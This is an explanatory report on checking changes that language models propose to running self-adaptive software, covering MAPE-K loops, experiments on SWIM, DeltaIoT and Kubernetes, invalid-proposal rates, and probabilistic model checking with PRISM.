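# Formal verification of changes that language models propose to running self-adaptive software

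## Self-adaptive software and where the check sits

Self-adaptive software monitors itself and its surroundings while it runs, and changes its own configuration to keep meeting its requirements. For example, a web shop might start extra servers when traffic rises. For most of the field's history, such software derived its changes from rules or mathematical models that engineers created. Since about 2023, researchers have also let large language models propose changes. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text and answers a written prompt with more text. It can suggest a sensible change for a situation that no engineer described in advance, but it can also suggest a harmful one just as fluently. A formal verifier can test each suggestion before the system carries it out. This program calculates from a mathematical model whether the change would keep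 the system within its requirements.

In 2001, IBM warned in a manifesto that systems with tens of millions of lines of code were becoming almost impossible to manage. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, proposed systems that manage themselves once administrators set high-level objectives. Most later work on self-adaptive software uses a feedback loop that grew out of this proposal.

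### One change, step by step

A self-adaptive system has two parts. The managed system does the work that users want, such as serving web pages. The managing system observes the managed system and reconfigures it. Both operate in an environment, which *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) defines as what the managing system can monitor but not control. For a web shop, the environment is the customers and their traffic.

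The managing system usually follows the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, using shared knowledge).

*Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) describes a typical managed system, the open-source auction site RUBiS. A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several web servers. The managing system can add or remove servers and adjust a *dimmer*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of responses with optional content, such as recommendations of related products. Every response includes the details of the product itself. *SWIM*, by Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan, presents a simulated web application on which research groups can compare their methods under identical conditions. A laptop can simulate 60 servers handling 18 hours of traffic, or 29 million requests, in five minutes, which partly explains SWIM's popularity.

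Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, connected a language model to SWIM and illustrate their design with one incident. The monitor reports a response time of 900 milliseconds, and the analysis step finds that this exceeds the critical threshold of 750. A full round of the language model's reasoning took about 7.6 seconds on average, which is too slow for an emergency, so a fixed rule does the planning and sets the dimmer to 70 percent. An adapter then translates that decision into a command for the web service. Three customers in ten no longer get recommendations, and the pages load quickly again.

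On a later pass through the loop, the language model plans how to bring the dimmer back to 1.0. It retrieves from the knowledge base the record of the spike, which indicates high server load, and considers adding a server. It then queries a predictive model of the service, which forecasts a response time safely below 750 milliseconds even with all the optional content restored. The language model then proposes adding a server. In this report, a proposal is a change that the language model has suggested but the system has not yet executed.

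The two passes differ in timing. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes reactive adaptation, which follows a violation, from proactive adaptation, which uses predictions to prevent one. Prediction helps most when a change takes effect slowly, as in SWIM, where a new server takes 60 seconds to start. It also makes a proposal harder to judge. Checking that 900 is more than 750 is easy, but whether an extra server will suffice a minute from now depends on a forecast.

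### Quantitative requirements and Markov models

A program can check some limits from the proposal alone. If the operator allows at most three servers, for example, it can count the servers in the proposal. The proposal alone is not enough to check requirements on the system's behaviour. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives examples of such quantitative requirements for computer networks: the probability that a server takes more than one second to respond is at most 0.02, long-run availability is at least 98 percent, and the mean time to failure is at least 200 hours. To check a proposal against any of these, the verifier needs a description of how the system would behave after the change, including the probabilities of random events.

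A Markov chain models a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. For example, a web service might be *normal*, *overloaded* or *down*. For each current state, the chain gives the probability that the service will be in each of the three states a minute later, and these probabilities add up to 1. The defining assumption is that the next state depends only on the current one, not on how the service got there.

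A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions, each with its own transition probabilities. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the managing system has two actions available when the service is *overloaded*. If it lowers the dimmer, the service returns to *normal* with probability 0.99 and goes *down* with probability 0.01. If it adds a server, the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.04, because the old servers must carry the load until the new one has started. Only lowering the dimmer meets the requirement that an overload leads directly to an outage with probability at most 0.02.

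A controller, also called a *strategy* or *policy* in much of the literature, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Once a controller fixes every choice, the decision process becomes an ordinary Markov chain, and the probability in the requirement has a definite value. Probabilistic model checking computes that value and compares it with the threshold. One can read the value off an arrow in the toy example, but computing it takes an algorithm in a model with thousands of states and many loops.

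### Between Plan and Execute

The natural place for this computation is after the plan exists and before anything acts on it:

Monitor → Analyse → Plan → **verification gate** → Execute

The gate takes in the proposal, the current model of the system and its environment, and the requirements. The model needs to be current because last week's traffic figures may no longer describe the service. The gate returns a verdict, the numbers behind it, and feedback on where the proposal fell short. The numbers are worth keeping because a verdict alone would not show how narrowly a proposal failed. In an example from *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026), a controller written by a language model reaches a probability of 0.793 against a threshold of 0.8.

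Engineers set aside a place for a check between planning and execution well before language models arrived. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes "assurance planners" that check whether a plan is correct before the executors perform it, and a second check after execution of whether the system is still in a safe state. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) presents the MAPLE-K loop, in which the L stands for *Legitimate*, a phase between Plan and Execute that verifies and validates the safety of the suggested plan. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), the European project RoboSAPIENS is developing methods and tools around this loop, with access to four real robotic systems.

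A verifier's place in an architecture reveals little about how strict its checks are. POLARIS has its verifier in the right place, since proposals from both the emergency rule and the language model must go through it. Pandey and colleagues list three ways to build it: a lightweight checker for fixed limits such as the maximum of three servers, a monitor for rules about sequences of actions, such as one that stops the system from switching back and forth, or an interface to a formal model checker. Their experiments used the lightweight checker. When the language model proposed an extra server, the verifier could therefore confirm that the total stayed within three. The forecast that response time would stay below 750 milliseconds came from a tool that the language model consulted while planning, and the verifier did not repeat that calculation. The proposal would still have passed if the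 language model had skipped the tool or misread its output.

### The 2012 argument

The case for putting a real model checker into the loop goes back to *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012). The paper starts from a standard definition of correctness. Let *S* be the software's specification, *D* the assumptions about its environment, and *R* the requirements. Before deployment, engineers show that *S* and *D* together imply *R*. Even a flawless proof can lose its value later, because the environment changes and *D* may no longer describe it. The usual remedy is maintenance, in which developers revise, retest and redeploy the software. A system that must run continuously and adapt as soon as a change occurs cannot wait for that.

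Their example is a medical-assistance service. It sends patient data to an analysis service, and depending on the result it changes the patient's drugs, raises an alarm or does nothing. One requirement limits the probability that a call to the analysis service leads to a failed alarm to at most 0.005. At design time the analysis service fails with probability *y* = 0.0015, a successful analysis calls for an alarm with probability 0.12, and the alarm service fails with probability *x* = 0.04. The probability in question is therefore

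(1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x* = 0.9985 × 0.12 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0048,

and the system passes. It passes narrowly. Put a slightly worse alarm service into the formula, and the requirement fails once *x* exceeds about 0.0417. An engineer who checked the design before release did nothing wrong, yet a drift of less than two tenths of a percentage point in somebody else's service is enough to invalidate the result.

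Calinescu and colleagues propose running the verifier inside the loop. The monitoring step re-estimates failure rates from observed behaviour and updates the model. The analysis step then rechecks the requirements on the updated model, which can reveal a violation before it happens. For example, an alarm failure after a patient presses the button does not involve the analysis service, but it raises the estimate of *x*, so the verifier predicts a violation of the requirement above. In the planning step, the verifier finds the combinations of available alarm and analysis services that satisfy all the requirements, and the system switches to one of them.

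Calinescu and colleagues credit John Rushby with the earlier view that any reconfiguration at run time must come with a certification that the new configuration is dependable. They added quantitative properties, namely reliability, performance and cost. They had applied the approach with the model checker PRISM to power management, data centres and service selection, with acceptable overheads for small and medium-size systems. By their own formula, a proof covers the reconfigured software only as long as *D* is accurate, so their claim of "irrefutable proof" that the software complies with its requirements is too strong.

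In this scheme the verifier does much of the planning. It checks combinations of services from a known set and keeps those that pass, so a separate check afterward would find few further errors.

### Why language models brought the argument back

A conventional planner relies on rules or models that someone has to supply, and these cover only what that person thought of. Pandey and colleagues argue that rule-driven controllers generalise poorly to new situations and that model-based planners require extensive modelling at design time. A language model instead needs a plain-language description of the goals and constraints. In their SWIM experiments, the two built-in rule sets scored 2,647 and 1,740 on a combined measure of utility, with roughly 29 and 35 percent of responses late. POLARIS with GPT-5 did much better than both, scoring 5,445 with about 6 percent late.

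The language model's advantage over the best model-based planners is much less clear. In an earlier study, Cobra scored 5,378 with 3.3 percent late responses, and PLA scored 5,306 with 0.6 percent. The language model's utility was about one percent higher, but more of its responses were late. Pandey and colleagues nevertheless describe its response-time violations as lower than the baselines'. On a well-understood test system, the language model's main advantage is therefore that it saves expert work.

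*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey and research roadmap, covers the broader case. In a search that ran to June 2024, Li and colleagues found 5,874 publications on generative AI and kept 219 as relevant to self-adaptation. Only three of the 5,874 came from the self-adaptive systems conferences, so most of the proposed roles are borrowed from neighbouring fields. Language models could help a monitor turn raw logs into structured data and forecast load. In analysis and planning, they could supply hints to a conventional search algorithm or act as the planner. They could also draft the system models that the loop keeps as knowledge. Li and colleagues expect little benefit in the execute step, which is often straightforward, except where a robot must turn a high-level plan into movements.

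Their most ambitious suggestion concerns conditions that nobody foresaw. If the existing components are inadequate, a language model could search online for a new programming interface, read its documentation and add it to the options from which the system chooses. No check before deployment could have covered the resulting configuration, because it did not exist then. Calinescu and colleagues worried in 2012 about an environment that changes after release. The problem is harder here because the list of possible changes to the system also grows after release.

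The planner has also become a source of uncertainty. Li and colleagues point out that a language model may give different outputs for the same input, so a good answer in testing does not guarantee a good one in operation. It may also hallucinate and produce false or misleading content. They consider this manageable at design time, when people can inspect the output, and also when another algorithm evaluates the language model's suggestions. The difficult case is a language model that directly produces the final outcome at run time. A verification gate avoids that case by making the output a candidate that something else evaluates. Arya and colleagues rely on such verification for their guarantee, so they need not assume that the language model's output meets the requirements.

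The gate needs a mathematical model of the system, and part of the appeal of language models was that nobody would have to build one. Somebody must still define the system's states, estimate the probabilities of moving between them and write the requirements in a formal language. Li and colleagues found no research that used language models to improve verification directly, but they found several projects that used them to translate plain-language descriptions into formal models and specifications. That would save labour, but language models would then produce both the proposed changes and the formal model and requirements used to check them. The gate cannot detect errors in that model or those requirements.

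## What language models propose and how often it is invalid

Depending on the design, a language model may respond to the same overload with a single number, a list of steps or a complete program. The form of the response determines how much behaviour a check has to cover.

The smallest proposal is a parameter setting, which requires checking one new configuration. *Reimagining Self-Adaptation in the Age of Large Language Models* (Donakanti, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to control SWIM, the simulated web application. Its design, MSE-K, merges the analyse and plan steps into one step called *synthesize*. Every 200 seconds, the model received the current load, response time, dimmer value and number of servers, and chose whether to set the dimmer, add a server, remove a server or do nothing. With the dimmer at 0.8 and two servers running at 89 percent utilization, it output "1 0.6",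 where 1 is the action (set the dimmer) and 0.6 is the new value.

In a sequence of actions, each step changes the conditions for the next. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) includes load-balancing tasks in which a server can take on more traffic only while it has spare capacity. An assignment that works as the second step of a plan may be impossible as the fifth if the third step filled the server. A checker therefore has to step through the plan in order and track the state.

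A language model can also write code. *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026) describes an architecture that generates new functions for a program while it runs. The architecture produces test cases before the code and tries again if a test fails. In *HELIOS* (2026), a language model writes a policy offline as a program of about 40 lines, which then allocates cloud resources without further calls to the model. Such a policy is close to a full controller, as are the rule lists that Arya and colleagues had language models write. A check on a controller has to cover every state the system might reach.

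### Embedded models and agents

*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of connecting a language model to the system. In the embedded design, the model replaces only the analyse and plan steps of the MAPE-K loop. Ordinary code collects the measurements and includes them in a prompt for a yes-or-no answer on whether the system should adapt. If the answer is yes, the code prompts the model for a list of actions and carries them out. MSE-K has essentially this design.

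An agent runs the whole loop itself. Kara and colleagues gave it five tools: read the system's status, compute the metrics, look up recent history, execute an adaptation, or skip one. The agent decides how often to look before it acts. The embedded design has a visible point between planning and execution where a gate can go. With an agent, the only such point is the call to the tool that executes an adaptation, which is where Kara and colleagues put their checks.

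*Smart Adaptive Computing Across the Continuum* (2026), a taxonomy of resource management for connected devices and clouds, distinguishes a language model that acts directly from one that delegates the work to other autonomous agents. The *Accepted Papers* (2026) of SEAMS, a yearly conference on self-adaptive systems, include MAPER, by Paulo Maia of the State University of Ceará and colleagues. MAPER extends the MAPE-K loop with language-model reasoning for unanticipated situations.

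### The Karlsruhe experiments

Kara and colleagues provide the most direct count of invalid proposals, using two established test systems. DeltaIoT is a wireless sensor network whose managing system sets each sensor's transmission power and divides its traffic among the available links. Saving energy tends to increase packet loss. In Malware Infection, the managing system cuts links between computers to slow an infection and restores them later. Cutting more links protects more machines but leaves the network less connected. Both systems come with adaptation rules that experts wrote by hand.

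The study tested three open models: Ministral 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). Gemma does not support tool calls, so it ran only in the embedded design. Each configuration ran ten times with different random seeds.

Validation code checked the models' proposed actions before they reached the systems. On DeltaIoT, it required, among other things, a transmission power between 0 and 15. On Malware Infection, it blocked any cut that would split the network or leave a computer with fewer than two links, and it allowed only original links to be restored. It dropped invalid actions and logged the reason. "Invalid" here means that an action broke a structural rule of this kind, so a valid action could still be a bad choice.

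| Source of the actions | DeltaIoT: proposed → executed per step | DeltaIoT: invalid | Malware Infection: proposed → executed per step | Malware Infection: invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 4.5 → 4.5 | 0% | 9.4 → 9.4 | 0% |
| Random choice | 22.7 → 13.7 | 39.5% | 27.3 → 8.1 | 70.5% |
| Qwen, embedded | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6% | 9.2 → 5.2 | 43.5% |
| Ministral, embedded | 3.3 → 1.9 | 42.4% | 4.1 → 1.6 | 61.8% |
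| Gemma, embedded | 2.7 → 1.1 | 60.0% | 5.5 → 1.3 | 77.2% |
| Qwen, agent | 2.3 → 2.0 | 10.6% | 1.0 → 0.1 | 90.0% |
| Ministral, agent | 7.1 → 4.6 | 34.5% | 1.1 → 0.2 | 86.3% |

Several of these rates are worse than the random strategy's. The comparison makes the random strategy look worse than it was, because most of its rejected actions would have had no effect, but the language models' errors were often more consequential. On Malware Infection, between two thirds and nearly all of the rejected actions from Qwen and Ministral would have left a computer with too few links. On DeltaIoT, every rejected action from Gemma was an attempt to raise the transmission power beyond the maximum, as were about nine in ten from the embedded Qwen. Most of Ministral's rejected actions were faulty instructions for dividing traffic equally.

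These are elementary mistakes, and the models made them even though their instructions included the constraints. Kara and colleagues suspect that an agent loses track of limits that appear only in its tool descriptions as its record of earlier observations and tool calls grows, whereas an embedded model receives the limits again at every step. That would fit Qwen's results, since its error rate was higher as an agent on both systems. But on DeltaIoT, Ministral's error rate was lower as an agent, although the validator rejected more of its actions in total because it proposed so many more.

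The agents' rejection rates of 86 and 90 percent on Malware Infection come from few proposals. The agents proposed about one action per step, of which the validator rejected roughly 0.9. The embedded Qwen proposed nine per step and had four rejected. Its rejection rate was half as high, but the validator had to reject more than four times as many actions per step.

### Results against the expert rules

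Neither approach did better on every measure. On DeltaIoT, Qwen as an agent lost 6.5 percent of packets on average, against 11.4 percent under the expert rules, but it used about 12 percent more energy. Low packet loss alone is weak evidence of good adaptation, because a network that never adapted also had among the lowest losses, though its energy use was high. The embedded Gemma had similar results to that network, probably because so few of its proposals passed validation that it hardly adapted either.

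On Malware Infection, both agents kept about 90 percent of the computers healthy, compared with 81 percent for the expert rules. But Qwen's network kept only 80 percent of its possible connections, while the expert rules kept 89 percent. The agents executed only one action every five to ten steps. The data support Kara and colleagues' fairly modest conclusion that language models can serve as a stopgap where nobody has written rules, and that working expert rules are better left alone.

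The language models were also far slower than the rules, which needed about 2 milliseconds per decision. An embedded model took a median of 1 to 9 seconds, and an agent 11 to 45 seconds. Both test systems change slowly enough to tolerate this. A large cloud service may change too quickly, and cost becomes a problem there too. *HELIOS* considers 200 services that each need a decision every five minutes, or 57,600 decisions a day. At current prices for the strongest models, these decisions would cost $500 to $1,000 a day, while the computing capacity being managed costs $240 to $520. HELIOS therefore uses its language model to write the policy in advance.

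### Evidence from stronger models

Kara and colleagues chose small models so that others could reproduce the work, and they warn that larger ones may behave differently. Pandey and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SWIM, but they reported utility and late responses, not the share of proposals that the verifier rejected. The closest evidence comes from research on automated planning, where a program can check whether every action in a plan is possible.

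Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each on 50 planning tasks, 40 of them solvable. When the models wrote a full plan in advance, 46 to 64 percent of the plans for solvable tasks contained an impossible action, depending on the prompting method. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 percent of these tasks. When the models acted step by step through tools, the best result fell to 40 percent. The agents could have written the full plan first and then executed it, so the environment does not explain the drop. They could also check the current state at any time but did so before only 7 percent of their actions.

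The ten unsolvable tasks are also relevant to self-adaptation because sometimes no available configuration meets the requirements. The models recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. In nearly all the others, they proposed or tried something anyway.

These models are older and do not reason at length before they answer. Newer models plan much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 performed about as well as the conventional planners. A validation tool confirmed the solutions. Gemini still left 115 tasks unsolved, including some that no planner in the comparison solved.

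Strong models also differ. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on about 97 percent of the benchmark tasks with or without the pipeline. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but with the pipeline it reached 100 percent on three of the four task sets and more than 90 percent on the other.

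The experiment in *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) comes closer to a running system. It let Claude Sonnet propose repairs on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running applications across many machines. Users experienced a delay at the front end caused by a service further down the chain. Sonnet and a conventional planner with the same evidence both picked the right service in every run. The planners could choose from only a handful of permitted action types, which rules out many errors in advance.

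Frontier models would therefore probably produce far fewer invalid actions on DeltaIoT than the small models did, but these results don't show how many fewer. The planning tasks were also deterministic. They tested whether an action was possible and whether a plan reached its goal, and did not include requirements such as "at most 2 percent of requests fail".

### Checks on format and fixed limits

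The simplest check is whether a program can read the model's answer. In MSE-K, a parser turns "1 0.6" into a command for the web service. This check is necessary and takes almost no computation, but it catches few invalid plans. Only 1.3 percent of the plans that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues collected had a faulty format, while around half contained an impossible action.

Besides a parser, the design by Donakanti and colleagues includes a formal verifier that tests quantitative properties before execution and sends a failed proposal back for an alternative, but they did not use the verifier in the SWIM experiment. GPT-4 kept response times below 0.1 seconds, whereas they spiked above 6 seconds under SWIM's own reactive manager. Yet GPT-4's overall utility was only about 71 percent of the reactive manager's, because the prompt ranked response time above everything else and GPT-4 favored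 it at the expense of the other goals.

Fixed limits catch much more. They stopped the excessive transmission power and the isolated computers in the Karlsruhe experiments. ARBITER's limits are unusually thorough. Its validator checks each proposal against a list of permitted actions, budgets for resources and disruption, and a cap on simultaneous interventions, and it can require human approval. ARBITER also saves the earlier state and rolls the change back if a trigger fires during an observation period.

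Checking a limit may reveal little about performance, as POLARIS illustrates. Pandey and colleagues tested reduced versions of their system, all of which kept the check on the maximum number of servers. The share of late responses still ranged from 5.7 to 18.2 percent. The worst result came from removing a second language model that revises prompts and thresholds based on past results. A stricter check, in which the verifier repeated the response-time forecast, would have added no noticeable delay, because querying the predictive model took only about 12 milliseconds.

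In DeltaIoT, an action can stay within every limit and still break a requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor's packets travel over two radio links, that each link delivers 96 percent of them, and that the operator accepts a loss of at most 10 percent. Then 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92 of the packets arrive, so the loss is about 8 percent. To save energy, the language model proposes lowering one sensor's transmission power from 10 to 6. The format is correct, both values lie between 0 and 15, and no link disappears. But at the lower power, one of the two links delivers only 92 percent of its packets, so 0.96 × 0.92 ≈ 0.88 of the packets arrive and the loss rises to about 12 percent, more than the operator accepts.

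To catch this, the checker has to know how power affects delivery and how the two links combine. The expert rules in the Karlsruhe study are a real example. The validator rejected none of their actions, yet the network lost 11.4 percent of its packets on average. Kara and colleagues set no limit on packet loss, but the rules would have broken a limit of 10 percent.

### Trials in a simulator

A simulator can estimate the effect of an action before the real system carries it out. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on an application made of many small services. They injected faults and counted how many previously healthy services a repair damaged. A language model of roughly GPT-4's ability damaged 25.6 percent when it acted freely. Restricting it to five types of action reduced this to 14.2 percent, and adding their system, GuardedAct,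 reduced it to 5.2 percent. GuardedAct first tries each action on a simplified copy of the application that replays the last five minutes of measurements, then executes the action or refers it to a person. People had to review 35 percent of the actions, so the improvement was not due to the simulator alone.

GuardedAct's rule for executing an action shows how far a simulated trial can be from a test of a requirement. The system computes a confidence score

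*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*),

where *B* is the damage that the simulation predicts, *B*max is the largest predicted damage among the candidate actions for the same incident, and *r* is a fixed score for how easily people can undo this type of action. The action goes ahead if *RC* is at least 0.6. For returning to an earlier configuration, *r* is 0.9. Since *B* can never exceed *B*max, *RC* can never fall below 0.9, and the action passes however much damage the simulation predicts. For a restart, *r* is 0.1, so it passes if its predicted damage is at most 44 percent of the worst candidate's. If the worst candidate would be a catastrophe, the rule can approve a restart that would be merely terrible. An operator who needs an absolute limit on damage does not get one from this formula.

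*Tapas are free!* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated trials for code. Its system, TAPA, defends a network against floods of malicious traffic. A trained policy chooses a general aim, such as observing or defending, and a language model writes the small programs that carry it out. When performance drops, the language model combines old programs or writes new ones, and TAPA tries them in a simulation before replacing any program. In one illustration, the attacked server responds only 22 percent of the time. Combining rate limiting and blacklisting raises this to 72 percent in the simulation, which counts as acceptable, so TAPA adopts the combination.

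Across five attack scenarios, TAPA kept the server responsive 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 48.1 percent for fixed rules and 27.6 percent for GPT-4o making the decisions directly. Trying programs out first worked clearly better than letting a language model act unchecked, although TAPA also had the trained policy and a library of earlier programs. But finding that a program is acceptable in the simulation is much weaker than finding that it meets the requirement with probability at least 0.995.

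Checking a strict reliability requirement by simulation takes many runs. Suppose a configuration must succeed with probability 0.995, and it succeeds in all 100 independent simulated runs. A configuration that fails 2 percent of the time, four times the permitted rate, would do the same with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. If a configuration fails exactly 0.5 percent of the time, it takes 598 runs for its chance of succeeding in every one to fall below 5 percent. At GuardedAct's average of 8.2 seconds per simulated action, running these one after another takes about 82 minutes, and users wait for the repair during that time.

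Running more simulations also doesn't correct errors in the simulator itself. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that replayed measurements cannot reproduce all the random behaviour of a live system, and that their map of service dependencies may be incomplete. The diagnosis that precedes the repair can be wrong too. Restarting the wrong service may look safe in the simulation, and GuardedAct can then execute the restart automatically.

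## How a proposed configuration is checked against numerical requirements

Probabilistic model checking calculates a success probability directly from a Markov model instead of estimating it from simulated trials. If the model is accurate, one computation can determine whether a configuration succeeds with probability at least 0.995.

In this example with invented numbers, a web service needs an outside provider to process each request and can retry failed attempts. Provider A succeeds with probability 0.9 per attempt and charges 1 cent. Provider B succeeds with probability 0.97 and charges 3 cents. Both also charge for failed attempts. The operator allows up to three attempts per request and requires each request to succeed with probability at least 0.995, at an expected cost of at most 1.5 cents. The language model proposes provider A with two attempts.

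### From the answer to a model

A program first has to read the proposal. This is easiest if a schema restricts the answer in advance, by listing the fields that it may contain and the values that each field may take. In the example, the provider must be A or B, and the number of attempts must be a whole number from 1 to 3. The language model's answer is then

`{"provider": "A", "attempts": 2}`

An answer with provider C or 2.5 attempts would fail here, before the gate computes any probability. Arya and colleagues use a schema for the rule lists that their language models write. Their parser also rejects any rule containing a number other than 0 or 1, because a rule about "row 7" would probably work on only one map.

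The gate then inserts the values into a template, which is a Markov model with some parameters left unset. *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gerasimou, 2016) distinguishes *configurable* parameters, which the system can choose, from *observable* parameters, which it has to measure. The provider and the number of attempts are configurable, while A's success rate is observable. A proposal should set only configurable parameters. If it could also set A's success rate, a hallucinated value of 0.99 would make a failing proposal pass.

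Engineers write the template once. In the language of PRISM, a free model checker, it could look like this:

```
dtmc
const int n;       // attempts allowed: from the proposal
const double c;    // price per attempt: from the price list
const double p;    // success rate: from the monitor

module request
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = open, 1 = succeeded, 2 = failed
  k : [1..3] init 1;   // number of the current attempt
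  [call] s=0 & k<n -> p : (s'=1) + (1-p) : (k'=k+1);
  [call] s=0 & k=n -> p : (s'=1) + (1-p) : (s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "cost"
  [call] true : c;
endrewards

label "success" = s=1;
label "finished" = s>0;
```

The first line that starts with `[call]` covers every attempt except the last. The call succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the service moves on to the next attempt. The second `[call]` line covers the last attempt, after which a failure is final. For the language model's proposal, the gate sets *n* = 2, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.9. The probabilistic model uses 0.9 as an exact value, although it is only the monitor's estimate.

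A setting can also change the probabilities in the model. Gerasimou models an underwater vehicle that can switch its sensors on and off and choose its speed. A sensor's measurement is accurate with probability 1 − *α* × speed, where *α* depends on the sensor. With *α* = 0.1, nine in ten measurements are accurate at 1 metre per second and six in ten at 4 metres per second. The same template covers every speed, so checking a proposal to go faster doesn't require a new model.

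### Requirements as formulas

The model checker also needs the requirements in a formal language. For Markov chains, engineers commonly use probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, which can express statements about what happens over time and how likely it is. In the notation that PRISM's *The P operator* explains, the first requirement is

`P>=0.995 [ F "success" ]`

Read aloud, this is: "The probability of eventually reaching a state with the label *success* is at least 0.995." The F stands for "eventually". PRISM treats costs as rewards, so the cost requirement starts with an R:

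`R{"cost"}<=1.5 [ F "finished" ]`

"The expected total cost until the request has finished is at most 1.5."

The second formula refers to *finished* rather than *success* because, with two attempts, one request in a hundred never succeeds. By the usual definition, the expected cost of reaching a state is infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it, so a formula with *success* would reject all six options, however low their costs. Calinescu and colleagues avoid this problem in their medical-assistance service by using a cost formula that lists every way in which handling a request can end, including a failed analysis.

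Other formulas limit the time or the order of events. Gerasimou requires that the vehicle's sensors take an accurate measurement within the first second with probability at least 0.95. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* includes formulas for long-run averages, such as a limit of 0.7 on average power consumption. The alarm requirement of Calinescu and colleagues uses "until", which the formula abbreviates to U:

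`"analysis-service" => P<=0.005 [ !"request" U "failed-alarm" ]`

After each call to the analysis service, the probability that an alarm fails before the next request arrives must be at most 0.005. Without the condition about the next request, the formula would also count alarms that fail during later requests.

Such formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. One of Gerasimou's examples is a train booking site where customers either print their tickets or have them shipped. The requirement in English is that customers print at least 75 percent of purchased tickets. The formula gives the probability that a customer finishes successfully without using the shipping service, but it also counts customers who never buy anything. With Gerasimou's figures, that probability is about 0.36, whereas the probability that a customer who completes a purchase prints the tickets is about 0.39. Both are far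 below 0.75, so the requirement fails either way. If the threshold were 0.37, the formula would report a violation even though the requirement was met.

### Computing the values

To compute a success probability, the model checker sets up one equation per state. Let *x*ₛ be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from state *s*, and let *P*(*s*, *t*) be the probability of moving from *s* to *t* in one step. Then

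- *x*ₛ = 1 if *s* is a goal state,
- *x*ₛ = 0 if no path leads from *s* to a goal state,
- *x*ₛ = Σₜ *P*(*s*, *t*) × *x*ₜ for every other state.

The last line averages over the possible next states. The line with the zero is necessary because a failed request stays failed, so the ordinary equation for that state would be *x* = *x*, which is true of any number. The checker therefore first searches the graph of states for such dead ends and sets their probability to 0.

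For provider A with two attempts, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the success probabilities just before the first and second attempts:

*x*₂ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

*x*₁ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *x*₂ = 0.99

Expected cost works in the same way, except that each step adds its own cost and a finished request costs nothing more:

*e*ₛ = *cost*(*s*) + Σₜ *P*(*s*, *t*) × *e*ₜ

The second attempt costs 1 cent, and one request in ten needs it, so *e*₁ = 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.10. The proposal meets the cost requirement, but the gate rejects it because its success probability of 0.990 is below 0.995.

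| Option | Success probability | At least 0.995? | Expected cost (cents) | At most 1.5? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one attempt | 0.900 | no | 1.00 | yes | rejected |
| A, two attempts (the proposal) | 0.990 | no | 1.10 | yes | rejected |
| **A, three attempts** | **0.999** | **yes** | **1.11** | **yes** | **passes** |
| B, one attempt | 0.970 | no | 3.00 | no | rejected |
| B, two attempts | 0.9991 | yes | 3.09 | no | rejected |
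| B, three attempts | 0.99997 | yes | 3.09 | no | rejected |

Only provider A with three attempts passes. The third attempt adds 0.01 cents to the expected cost because only one request in a hundred reaches it. Those requests cost 3 cents each, but the formula still holds because it limits only the average. An operator who wants to limit the cost of individual requests needs a probability formula.

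If the measurements drift, the result of the check can reverse, as with the alarm service in the 2012 example. Three attempts are no longer enough once A's success rate falls below about 0.829.

The equations become harder to solve when a system can return to earlier states. On Gerasimou's booking site, a customer who has searched for a ticket searches again with probability 0.70, goes on to buy with probability 0.29, and otherwise meets an error. The buying step leads to shipping with probability 0.49, to a printed ticket with 0.30 and back to the search with 0.20. Shipping succeeds with probability 0.88 and leads back to the search with 0.10. The equations now depend on each other:

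*x*(search) = 0.70 × *x*(search) + 0.29 × *x*(buy)

*x*(buy) = 0.20 × *x*(search) + 0.49 × *x*(shipping) + 0.30

*x*(shipping) = 0.10 × *x*(search) + 0.88

Solving the equations gives *x*(search) ≈ 0.931, so the site meets Gerasimou's requirement that at least 90 percent of visits end successfully. If a controller allows several actions in a state, the checker uses the least favourable one rather than an average.

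### Stopping too early

A realistic model can have millions of such equations. Solving them directly, as one does by hand, would usually take too long or need too much memory, so PRISM uses iterative methods, which repeatedly improve an approximate solution.

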